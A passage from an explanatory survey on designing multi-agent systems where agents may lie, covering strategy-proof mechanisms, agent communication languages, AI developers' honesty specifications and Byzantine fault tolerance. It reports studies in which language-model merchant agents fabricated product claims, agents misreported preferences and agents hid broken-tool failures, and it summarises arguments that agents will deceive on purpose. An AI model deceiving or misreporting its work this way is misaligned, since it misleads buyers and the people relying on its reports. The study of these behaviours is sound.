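| All-or-nothing | Phantom | Can pay if undiscovered | Never pays | The partner may have to do the task and find it missing. With concave costs, the liar's chance of doing everything never falls |
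| All-or-nothing | Decoy | Can pay | Never pays | A decoy can lengthen the joint round but not the liar's own. Concave costs rule this out |
| Mixed | Hidden | Can pay | Can pay | If the partner has a task at the same address, the deal may send the liar there anyway |
| Mixed | Phantom | Can pay if undiscovered | Never pays | The partner may have to do the task. With concave costs, the liar takes on at least as much extra work as it avoids |
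| Mixed | Decoy | Can pay | Never pays | The agents may settle on an all-or-nothing deal, where decoys can pay. With concave costs, the extra work again cancels any saving |

A large enough penalty for missing tasks therefore deters phantoms under both kinds of deal that use a coin, but it does nothing against decoys. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that with subadditive costs and all-or-nothing deals, an agent that knows its own round is longer than its partner's can construct a decoy that may help it and will never hurt it, even if it doesn't know where its partner's letters are going.

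If costs are concave, designers who use all-or-nothing deals don't need to worry about any of the three lies. But these theorems apply only to two agents and measure cost only by distance travelled. If one agent delivers everything while the other stays at the post office, the letters may arrive later than if both had set out. The theorems also require tasks that don't interfere with one another. Rosenschein and Zlotkin found lying harder to prevent where one agent's actions can undo another's, as when both are rearranging the same blocks.

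### Agents that may fail at the task

A supplier's agent that promises delivery by Friday knows at best how likely it is to succeed. In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) looked for rules that work when only the agent itself knows its cost and its chance of failing despite its best efforts. Their model therefore includes both honest failure and the temptation to overclaim.

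Porter and colleagues propose basing the payment on what actually happens. Choosing the agent that claims to be most reliable and paying it a fixed sum for success does not work, because if trying costs nothing, every agent will claim to be certain of success. A standard second-price rule also fails, because the payment would depend on how much value the winner claimed it would deliver, which the winner could inflate.

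In their example, a completed job is worth 210 to the buyer.

| Agent | Cost of trying | Chance of success | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 0.5 × 210 − 30 = 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 210 − 100 = 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 0.9 × 210 − 60 = 129 |

Agent 3 gets the job. The buyer credits it with 210 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and in either case subtracts 110, the value that agent 2 would have produced. So agent 3 receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. On average it makes 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19, which is how much more value it produces than agent 2 would have.

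If agent 1 falsely claims that it is certain to succeed, it wins the job with a declared value of 180, but the buyer now subtracts agent 3's 129. Agent 1 receives 81 if it succeeds and pays 129 if it fails, so it loses 54 on average after its costs. The only extra jobs an agent can win by overclaiming are ones that lose it money on average.

Porter and colleagues assume that each agent knows its own chance of success, but many language-model agents do not. If agent 3 sincerely believes its chance is 90 per cent when it is really 50, it loses 65 on average. The buyer is no worse off, because it keeps 110 after paying for a success and collects a fine of 110 after a failure. The rule therefore protects the buyer equally well against lies and honest overconfidence. Like Mittal's tests, though, it deters only lies, so the overconfident agent 3 still takes a job that agent 2 should have had.

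Few real suppliers would accept a fine of 110 for a failure that was not their fault. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that agents can suffer large losses and say they do not know how to minimise this risk.

The buyer can lose too. Suppose it values two tasks at 3 if both are completed and at nothing otherwise. If only one agent can do each task cheaply, each agent can claim credit for the whole 3, so the buyer pays 6 for something worth 3. Porter and colleagues prove that when a buyer values tasks in combination, no mechanism can guarantee all four of these conditions: telling the truth is the best policy, the right agents get the work, honest agents are no worse off on average, and the buyer has no expected loss.

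Another difficulty arises when one task depends on another. In one example, a second agent can carry an object over the last leg of a route only if a first agent gets it that far. If the first agent succeeds half the time, as it claims, the second expects to gain 2.5. If the first always fails, the second loses money every time. The first agent's lie therefore gives the second a reason to lie, because by claiming to be unreliable too, it can get the buyer to choose a different route. For dependent tasks, the best Porter and colleagues can offer is a rule that makes telling the truth each agent's best choice as long as the others are also truthful.

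They find a better solution when the buyer can check each agent's costs afterwards. The buyer refunds those costs and pays each agent a small share of the overall gain as a bonus, so each agent wants to maximize that gain. The buyer then expects no loss, and keeping the shares small also limits how much the agents can lose.

### Enforcement and collusion

An incentive-compatible mechanism still needs someone to enforce it. An agent that loses the coin toss and has to deliver every letter would be better off walking away, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that some outside authority prevents this. Porter and colleagues' mechanism needs an authority that can collect fines from an agent that has already failed. An agent that can disappear and return under a new name may escape both authorities.

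The guarantee that honest bidding is best applies to each agent acting alone, but agents can still gain by colluding. In the telephone auction, AT&T could agree to bid 23 cents instead of 20. MCI would still win with its bid of 18 but would receive 23, and the two could share the extra 3 cents. AT&T would give up nothing, since it would have lost the call anyway. It also couldn't profit by breaking the agreement, because it would have to undercut MCI's bid of 18 and carry the call at a loss. Paying the winner the second-lowest bid therefore makes this kind of agreement easy to keep.

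### Do language-model agents see that honesty pays?

The proofs assume that agents recognise their best strategy and follow it. People often don't, even when the rules make honesty their best strategy. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether language-model agents do better.

In each trial, five agents represented job seekers, students or parents, and each had a true ranking of five companies, high schools or nurseries. Each agent submitted a ranking, which could differ from its true one, and a mechanism then assigned the places. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a profitable lie. The researchers explained the mechanism without naming it or saying whether ranking truthfully was the best strategy. They ran every combination of scenario, preferences,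 model and mechanism 100 times.

The simplest of the five mechanisms is random serial dictatorship. The agents take turns in random order, and each gets its favourite among the places that are left, so a false ranking can only hurt it. Under deferred acceptance, applicants apply to their first choice, and each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, where they can still displace someone, so they lose nothing by trying for a popular company first. Under the Boston mechanism, every acceptance is final. An applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find its second choice already taken, so it can do better by falsely ranking a safer option first.

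The other two procedures are more complicated. Top trading cycles treats a company's priorities as rights that applicants can swap, and applicants can never gain by lying. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance removes applications that displaced someone else but were later rejected, then runs the procedure again. This gives some applicants better places but occasionally lets an applicant gain by lying.

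| Mechanism | Is honesty always best? | Truthful rankings by language-model agents | By people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | Lowest of the five | – |

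The comparison with people is fairest for the two versions of deferred acceptance, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and preferences from an experiment with human subjects. The agents were more truthful than the people under both versions. They were more truthful under the version that fully rewards honesty than under the other, while the people had shown the opposite pattern.

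The agents often misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, so they were not telling the truth out of habit. Those that misreported tended to get better places. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, their lies often backfired. Under top trading cycles no lie could help, yet some agents lied anyway. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that these agents either misunderstood the complicated procedure or reasoned too cleverly, but could not tell which. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the same problem was about jobs than when it was about schools or nurseries, although the three problems are the same in theory.

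The high rates may partly reflect the models' training data. In their reasoning, some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy, although the instructions mentioned neither. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that designers should publish explanations of their mechanisms for future models to learn from. But no textbook will explain a company's new bidding system, and an agent may not work out for itself that honesty is its best strategy.

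### A penalty based on complaints

In these mechanisms, the designer can calculate the outcome from the reports or check whether a job succeeded. An online marketplace often has no such check on its sellers' claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a marketplace could still use customers' complaints to make honesty profitable.

In their simulation, 30 merchant agents wrote listings for real products. Each agent saw only some of its product's true features and could add others. A claim counted as fabricated if the product's full record did not support it, so an invented feature that happened to be true did not count. The measure therefore tracks whether claims were false, regardless of what the agent believed. Agents running on four different models fabricated 63 to 80 per cent of the time when they were told to be honest but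 were under pressure to compete. Rewording the instruction did not reliably help.

The marketplace can't simply lower a seller's rating for every complaint, because satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake. It also can't treat all sellers alike, because customers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less when those sellers mislead them. Yang and colleagues' penalty allows for both:

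fall in rating = *c* × (1 + 3.6 × current rating) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

The rating runs from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty. A lower rating means fewer sales. The rating doesn't fall if the complaint rate is below 7.5 per cent, which is one and a half times the assumed rate of mistaken complaints. Above that threshold, a seller with a perfect rating is penalised 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with a rating of zero.

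Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, but lost 4 to 11 per cent of them under five alternatives without the threshold. For all four models, the penalty also produced the lowest combined total of harm to misled buyers and losses to honest sellers.

But the penalty hardly changed what the agents wrote, and they went on fabricating while their ratings and sales fell. They changed only when the researchers added a note after a round in which an agent's rating had fallen. The note told the agent to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have reduced them, and it stayed in place for the rest of the run. Fabrication then fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had fabricated most, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. A neutral note delivered at the same moments had almost no effect.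 Explaining the penalty in the agents' instructions left fabrication at around 50 per cent.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest and were not just obeying the note. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because agents shown a similar note in every round became more honest even in a market where lying carried no penalty. The wording alone can therefore make agents more honest, and the main experiment had no group that received the same note without a penalty. In practice, the seller's owner would have to install the note, and an owner who profits from false claims may not want to.

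The penalty also depends on facts that a marketplace's operator may not know. Yang and colleagues propose using the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate the rate of mistaken complaints. This works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group, which might not be true in a market full of agents like those in their study. The figure of 3.6 comes from an assumption about how much less customers scrutinise trusted sellers, which the operator cannot learn from complaints alone.

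The researchers also told some agents to exploit the threshold by fabricating only as much as they could without being penalised. An agent that calculated this limit perfectly could have misled about 2 per cent of buyers without losing any reputation. The agents misjudged the limit and fabricated 47 to 77 per cent of their added claims. Their ratings collapsed, but they still misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers. Yang and colleagues did not test merchants that collude. A group of sellers could, for instance, file false complaints against an honest rival until its complaint rate passed 7.5 per cent and the marketplace penalised it.

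## Can agents be required or built to be honest?

Designers can change a market's rules to try to make lying unprofitable, but sellers are still free to lie. Designers have also tried to make agents themselves honest, starting with agent communication languages. Several groups developed these languages in the 1990s so that programs from different companies could understand one another. Each message carries a label with a fixed meaning, such as "inform" or "request".

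One such standard came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Its 2002 version defined 22 kinds of message, and an agent that used one had to follow its definition (FIPA, 2002).

### Say only what you believe

Under FIPA's definition, agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a statement φ only if this condition holds:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The first part, Bᵢφ, is the sincerity condition and means that *i* believes φ. The rest means that *i* does not think *j* already has a view on φ, either a firm one (Bif) or a leaning (Uif). FIPA provided separate messages, "confirm" and "disconfirm", for receivers that are unsure or mistaken. The sender intends *j* to believe φ, but FIPA left *j* to decide whether to believe it by judging how sincere and reliable the sender is.

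Many other messages are built from "inform" and have the same condition. For example, an agent that replies "agree" to a request informs the other agent that it intends to do what was asked. An agent that passes on a statement in its own name must believe it first. FIPA also described a weaker form of relaying, in which the agent says only that the original sender wanted the statement made. This identifies the source, so a buyer that hears from three agents could see that they were all repeating one stock record.

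### The objection that nobody can check

*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) pointed out that a standard needs a way to test whether a program follows it. Nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to a program, so the sincerity condition could not be verified. *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh) adds that outsiders cannot see how another company's agent works, and that even full details of its construction would not be enough to determine what it believes.

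Ward and colleagues' behavioural test gives "belief" a clearer meaning, but it doesn't help the buyer much. Unlike an experimenter, the buyer can't correct the supplier's stock record and run the agent again.

Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with knowledge and define knowledge by the state of the program. A program knows that a statement is true if the statement is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the program is at the same step and has the same values in memory. An agent may then inform others only of what it knows. To check that agents obey this rule, a designer translates their programs into a logical formula and proves that the rule follows from it.

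This is stricter than sincerity, because an agent cannot know something false. Suppose the supplier's memory reads "200 pumps" whether the pumps are there or left yesterday without anyone updating the record. The agent then never knows that the pumps are in stock, so the rule forbids it to say they are, though it may still say what the record shows. The rule would prevent honest errors, but only by ruling out many useful statements about the world outside the program. The check also requires the supplier's code and a model of the warehouse. Such a proof is impractical for a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

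### Promises in public

Singh proposes defining a message by what its sender publicly commits to. A raised hand at an auction counts as a bid whatever the bidder meant by it, and clicking "submit" in an online shop authorises a payment. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh holds that anyone who sends a message claims that it is true, that they are sincere, and that they are justified in sending it. Each claim becomes a commitment, written C(debtor, creditor, content).

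Suppose a supplier, S, in a market, M, tells a buyer, B, "I will deliver by Friday." Let *d* stand for delivery by Friday, F for "at some time", R for "as events really turn out", and I for "intends".

| Claim | Commitment | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The promise will come true | C(S, B, RF*d*) | See whether the pumps have arrived by Friday night |
| The supplier means it | C(S, B, S I F*d*) | Only indirectly, for example if the supplier tells another customer that it won't be delivering |
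| The supplier is in a position to promise | C(S, M, promise ⇝ RF*d*) | Look at whether it keeps such promises |

(The arrow ⇝ means that making the promise implies that it will come true.)

Singh accepts that agents in an open system cannot reliably tell whether another agent is sincere. If sincerity is a commitment, the buyer can complain when the supplier contradicts itself. The buyer still cannot check what the supplier believes, so in practice it relies mainly on the first commitment.

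Under FIPA's "agree", the same sentence is a report of the supplier's present intention, so the two approaches lead to different conclusions about what happens next.

| What happened | FIPA's sincerity condition | Singh's commitment to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier meant to deliver and did | Met | Kept |
| It meant to deliver, but its stock record was out of date | Met | Broken, and the buyer can tell |
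| It never meant to deliver and didn't | Violated, but the buyer can't tell | Broken, and the buyer can tell |
| It never meant to deliver, but did so after another customer returned 200 pumps | Violated, but the buyer can't tell | Kept |

For a buyer that needs pumps, a commitment to deliver is more useful than the sincerity condition. The sincerity condition distinguishes a lie from an error, but the buyer cannot observe that difference. It can observe a breach of the commitment, which counts as a breach whether the cause was a lie or an error. The main weakness of the commitment is that the buyer learns of the breach only when the pumps fail to arrive. Singh allows for a further commitment that takes effect when an agent breaks the first, such as a duty to pay for pumps from another supplier. Commitments are also of little use for claims that the buyer can never check, such as "another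 customer has offered me more".

Neither approach prevents honest error. Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi (1999), in *The challenge of trust*, a report on a 1998 workshop, describe a scheme by a researcher named Demolombe that makes the reason clear. An agent is sincere if it believes what it says, and credible if what it believes is true. To get from "the supplier said it" to "it is so", the buyer has to assume both:

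the supplier says φ → the supplier believes φ → φ is true

An honesty rule helps ensure only that a supplier agent says what it believes about its stock, not that the belief is correct. A commitment gives the supplier a reason to check its stock before promising, which may make its belief more accurate, but a careful supplier can still be wrong.

### What AI companies ask of their models

Developers of language models now publish documents about how they want their models to behave. An honesty rule in such a document resembles FIPA's sincerity condition, except that a model has to learn the rule from English, while a programmer implements FIPA's condition from formal logic.

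Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. That example concerns humans, but Anthropic also asks Claude to keep the same core values with AI systems that guide it with humans in the same roles, while remaining sensitive to relevant differences between humans and AIs. Together, these passages mean that Claude should be honest when negotiating with a supplier's agent, although the second passage is general and Claude has to judge which differences are relevant. Claude may also treat another agent with suspicion if that agent is clearly adversarial.

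Anthropic protects users more explicitly. By default, it wants Claude to avoid deceiving users in any way that could seriously hurt them or that they would not accept, regardless of instructions from the operator, the business that deploys Claude. In a sale between two agents, the selling agent's owner is the operator and the buying agent is usually not a user, so the buyer relies on the general passage.

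OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines root-level rules, which developers and users cannot override, with defaults, some of which they can. For a buyer's agent, that distinction matters as much as the wording of any honesty rule, because the developer of the agent it deals with may be working for the seller. OpenAI also wants to reduce the risk of third parties misleading a model, for instance with instructions hidden in a website. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as partly a target and does not claim that OpenAI's models already follow it perfectly.

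Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft released a newer document, a 37-page draft, in September 2026. The draft centres on human control over highly capable AI and is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, so it cannot explain how any current model behaves.

A buyer's agent faces Wooldridge's problem with all these documents. It usually can't tell which model is answering, what instructions the seller added, or whether someone has retrained the model since its release.

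### How far instructions go

Instructions of this kind have had mixed results. A fairness objective nearly eliminated cheating in the repair markets, and agents with broken tools hid the problem about half as often when Guo and colleagues told them to report it. But the bidders for contracts and the online merchants kept making false claims after being told to be honest.

The agents' objectives may explain much of the pattern across these experiments. The sellers in the repair markets received fairness as their objective, so they had no competing reason to cheat. The bidders and merchants still had to win customers, and honesty constrained how they did so. The agents with broken tools were not competing with anyone. If this explanation is right, adding "be honest" to a sales agent's instructions will reduce deception less than changing its objective. However, no experiment has varied only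 the objective, and these experiments also differed in their tasks and models.

An instruction also lasts only as long as the agent's owner keeps it in place. Training is harder to remove, but its effects can be inconsistent. OpenAI trained GPT-5 against deception, yet the model was fully open about its failures in one of Guo and colleagues' two download tests and hid most of them in the other.

### The case for agents that deceive

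Castelfranchi expects some agents to deceive on purpose whatever designers do. Some will work for fraudulent owners, and others will deceive for reasons many people accept, such as protecting confidential data or getting their owner a better price. On this view, making an agent incapable of deception makes it worse at part of its job.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee aimed to build rational agents, whether or not rationality led them to lie, and left it to the receiver of a message to protect itself.

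The prediction about fraudulent owners is hard to dispute, since an owner who wants a lying agent will not adopt an honesty rule. The argument from bargaining is weaker because it depends on the rules of the auction. Castelfranchi's example is a buying agent that should not bid the full value of an item if it could get the item for less. That is good advice when the winner pays its own bid, but when the winner pays the second-highest bid, the agent loses nothing by bidding its true value.

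When haggling, an agent can offer $70 for an item it values at $100 without lying, but it would be lying if it said it couldn't pay more than $70. FIPA noticed that such offers fit its definitions awkwardly, and observed in a note on possible extensions that negotiators may not fully intend their opening bids and may be ready to accept another price. A low offer can still deceive by the behavioural definition if the agent makes it in order to get the seller to underestimate its limit, and the seller does. But a seller that expects low opening offers learns little from one and is not misled.

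### Declining to answer

An agent that wants to keep a secret can refuse to answer. Under FIPA's standard, an agent sends a "refuse" message if it is asked whether φ is true and does not want the other agent to know what it believes. Similarly, Anthropic says Claude may decline a request for help without giving its reasons, but should be open about declining.

That openness matters because silence can mislead. Demolombe's scheme also defines vigilant agents, which notice whenever φ is true, and cooperative agents, which say what they believe. If a buyer assumes that the supplier is both, it will take silence about delays to mean that there are none. A supplier that withholds news of a delay exploits this assumption. The workshop report calls this passive deception, in which an agent lets another miss something crucial or go on believing something false. A supplier that says "I won't discuss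 delivery times" also leaves the buyer uninformed, but the buyer knows that it is missing information.

Refusing to answer can also reveal the secret. Suppose a buying agent's limit is equally likely to be $70, $80, $90 or $100, and the seller knows that the agent never lies. The seller asks, "Is your limit at least $90?" An agent with a limit of $70 or $80 has a reason to say "no", because this truthful answer keeps the price down. If the agent says "no" in those cases and refuses only when the true answer is "yes", the seller can infer from a refusal that the limit is $90 or $100.

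To keep its limit secret, the agent has to refuse to answer no matter what that limit is. The seller then still considers all four limits equally likely. The agent does worse under this policy when its limit is low, because an honest "no" would have helped it. An agent that decides case by case will have an incentive to make an exception, so its designer should fix the policy before the agent learns its limit.

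The same problem explains why confidential databases use cover stories. If a shipping database refuses to describe a cargo only when the cargo is military, an unauthorised program can identify military cargoes from the refusals. The database could refuse to describe any cargo to that program, but then the program couldn't use it for ordinary enquiries. Secrecy can replace lying when an agent can refuse all questions of a given kind and still be useful, as it usually can when the secret is one number in a negotiation. Secrecy works less well when the agent has to answer most questions of that kind.

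### An honest agent among liars

An agent that never lies can lose business to one that lies. Suppose two suppliers compete for an order, and each can deliver by Friday half the time, independently of the other. An honest supplier says "yes" only when it can deliver, while a liar always says "yes". The buyer believes both and picks at random among those that say "yes".

| The two suppliers | Share of orders each one wins | Chance that the buyer gets the pumps on time |
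|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 37.5% each (nobody can deliver in the remaining 25%) | 75% |
| One honest, one liar | Honest 25%, liar 75% | 62.5% |
| Both liars | 50% each | 50% |

Each supplier wins more orders by lying, whatever its rival does, so both will lie if orders are all that count. If only one developer builds honesty into its agents, those agents lose orders and the others still mislead buyers. Developers therefore have some reason to adopt an honesty rule together, but each also has a reason to break it.

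A public commitment to compensate the buyer for late deliveries removes the advantage of lying in this example. Against an honest rival, a supplier that lies doubles its share of orders from 37.5 to 75 per cent, but it cannot deliver any of the extra orders on time. If an order earns 10 and the compensation is more than 10, the supplier loses money on each extra order. The buyer does not need to know whether the supplier was sincere. However, an honest supplier must also pay when it is mistaken. If one in ten of its promises fails through honest error and the compensation is 12, it earns an average of 8.80 per order instead of 10.

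## Can a group of agents work correctly when some messages are false?

Even a supplier that must pay compensation for every broken promise will break some by mistake. Designers can therefore assume that up to a certain number of agents may send any message, true or false, and look for a procedure that lets the rest work correctly. They then don't have to determine whether a false message was an error or a lie.

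*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes several generals who surround a city and must all attack or all retreat. They communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors who may tell different generals different things. The traitors represent computer components that fail in this way, which are said to have Byzantine faults.

In a warehouse, the general in command might be a scheduling agent that orders loading robots to "load" or "wait". If only some of them load, the lorry leaves half full. The procedure has to meet two conditions:

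- All working robots follow the same order.
- If the scheduler is working, they follow the order it sent.

### Why three agents are too few

Suppose a scheduler sends orders to two robots, A and B, and any one of the three agents may be faulty. The scheduler sends "load" to both robots, but B is faulty and tells A that the scheduler sent B "wait". The second condition requires A to load.

Now suppose the scheduler is the faulty one. It sends "load" to A and "wait" to B, and B truthfully tells A that its order was "wait". A has received the same messages as before, so it has to load here too. By the same reasoning, B has to obey the "wait" it received directly, whatever A reports. The two working robots follow different orders, which breaks the first condition. Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because a faulty agent can keep repeating what it said. Lamport and colleagues warn readers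 to distrust informal arguments like this one, but they cite a rigorous proof.

A group needs at least 3*f* + 1 agents to cope with *f* faulty ones, which means four agents for one fault and seven for two. To see why six agents can't cope with two faults, suppose they could, and let three computers run two agents each. One faulty computer would corrupt at most two agents, so the three computers could cope with it, which is impossible. Approximate agreement, such as starting within ten minutes of each other, requires just as many agents.

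### How four agents agree

When there is a third robot, C, the scheduler first sends each robot an order. Each robot then tells the other two what order it received. Finally, each robot follows the majority of the three orders it has received, one from the scheduler and two reported by the other robots.

| Faulty agent | Robot | Order from the scheduler | Reports from the other robots | Majority |
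|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot C | A | Load | B: load, C: wait | Load |
| Robot C | B | Load | A: load, C: wait | Load |
| Scheduler | A | Load | B: load, C: wait | Load |
| Scheduler | B | Load | A: load, C: wait | Load |
| Scheduler | C | Wait | A: load, B: load | Load |

A receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which agent was faulty, but it doesn't need to. When the scheduler is faulty, all three robots still have the same three orders, so they reach the same result. If the orders have no majority, the robots use a default such as "wait".

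This takes nine messages. With seven agents and up to two faults, the procedure adds another round of relaying and takes 156. If every agent has something to report, the group runs the procedure once per agent. All the working agents then hold the same list of reports and can apply the same rule to it.

The procedure assumes that messages arrive unaltered and that receivers know who sent them and can detect when a message is missing. Knowing the sender matters most in an open market, where a dishonest owner could register two of the four agents under different names and so exceed the limit of one fault.

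### What signatures change

Three agents are enough if each message carries a signature that nobody can forge. B can no longer invent a "wait" order, because it can't forge the scheduler's signature. If the scheduler signs "load" for A and "wait" for B, the robots exchange the signed orders and see the contradiction. This shows that the scheduler is faulty, so both fall back on the default. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' procedure works for any number of faulty agents.

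A signature proves who sent a message, but the message can still be false. If a supplier's agent signs "200 pumps in stock" from yesterday's record and some pumps have since been sold, every buyer can verify the signature but will still have the wrong stock count.

Agents can agree on a value that is wrong. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their procedures guarantee only that every processor uses the same value. They recommend several devices for important inputs, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. The warehouse could compare its stock record with a camera count and the dispatch log. This helps only if the sources don't all make the same mistake.

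### Faulty agents and selfish ones

The Byzantine model treats every departure from the procedure as a fault and needs fewer than a third of the agents to be faulty, unless they sign their messages. That is a reasonable limit for hardware failures, but in a market every agent may have something to gain by departing from the procedure. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, therefore distinguish three kinds of agent, whose initials give the model its name:

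- Byzantine agents may do anything, because they are broken, badly configured, hostile or pursuing some unknown goal.
- Altruistic agents follow the procedure even when they could gain by departing from it.
- Rational agents depart from it only if that raises their utility.

The model covers both malfunctioning agents and self-interested liars. The designer limits the number of Byzantine agents and makes it in the other agents' interest to follow the procedure, so the system can work even if none of them is altruistic.

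On this basis, Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service whose members store one another's files. It needs 3*f* + 2 members to cope with *f* Byzantine ones. Members take turns proposing what the group does next. If a proposer is slow, the others must end its turn, possibly without adopting its proposal. A selfish proposer could obstruct them, so the procedure excludes it from those steps, and the group needs an extra member as a result.

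The service deals with several kinds of lie:

- A member might sign a promise to store a file and later return the wrong data, also signed. Together, the two messages prove that it misbehaved.
- A member might ignore a request and claim that it never arrived. Requests therefore go through a witness, a record that the members maintain jointly, so a missing reply is also provable.
- A member might falsely report that a proposal never arrived, because that message is shorter and cheaper to send. The designers made it as long as the longest possible proposal, so the lie saves nothing.

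The prototype backed up 100 megabytes in under four minutes and could recover the data even if three of the ten members storing it failed. But it needs a trusted authority to decide who may join, and it assumes that selfish members don't collude. Those who do collude count as Byzantine, and the system can tolerate only a limited number of Byzantine members. The designers also had to know what members could gain by lying, mostly storage and network capacity. A supplier that lies about its own stock may not contradict anything it has signed, and making its message longer would not remove the profit from the sale.

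### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language-model agents can use these procedures, since ordinary code can handle the exchange of messages. The procedures work even if the faulty agents collude, as long as there are no more than *f* of them. But a question that misleads one language model may mislead them all, which would put the number of faulty agents above *f*.

Suppose three agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 85 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time, because all three are right 61.4 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 32.5 per cent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 85 per cent of the time.

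If one of the three agents deliberately votes for the wrong answer every time, the majority is right only when both honest agents are right. If their errors are independent, that happens 72 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one honest agent. Adding two more honest agents raises the figure to 89 per cent.

In recent measurements, language models came much closer to making mistakes together than to making them independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one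 expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × *r*)

With nine models and *r* = 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more similar models to the panel could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found a similar result. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The table compares majority votes with the best single model on this test and three of Kohli's.

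| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because a designer may not know in advance which model will be best. The nine models averaged 67.5 per cent on the first set, so the vote beat a randomly chosen model by 4.5 points on average. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible, since a third of the sentence pairs were the ones people disagreed on most.

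Newer models also fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no vote among their answers could have been right more than 94.8 per cent of the time. Seventeen is a small number, and some shared failures in such tests may come from faulty questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions that possibility after finding that four models all failed on 6 of 46 science questions.

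Using better models does not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided. Mixing developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim, in which case neither alerts anyone to the other's mistake. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *r*, then

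share of false claims that both accept = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two agents each accept 15 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 6.8 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 5.6 per cent, while halving each agent's error rate instead reduces it to 3.1 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, using a program that estimates from a model's internal state whether it accepts a claim. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9 per cent) than for pairs from the same family (9.8 per cent). With another such program, it was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9 per cent against 8.4). A checker's accuracy therefore matters more than who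 made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. The user gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In their tests, this exposed 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. It would not expose an agent that lies consistently, because that agent would accept "we have 200 pumps" and reject "we have fewer than 200".

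### Giving unreliable agents less weight

Instead of counting every vote equally, a group can discount agents that have recently made false claims. Jamshidi tested this on the six agents that answered general-knowledge questions. After each round, an outside checker assessed every agent's claims, and the agent's weight in the vote became

weight = 1 / (1 + λ × share of its claims that were false)

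where λ sets how severe the discount is. The system also switched off any agent with more than 20 per cent false claims.

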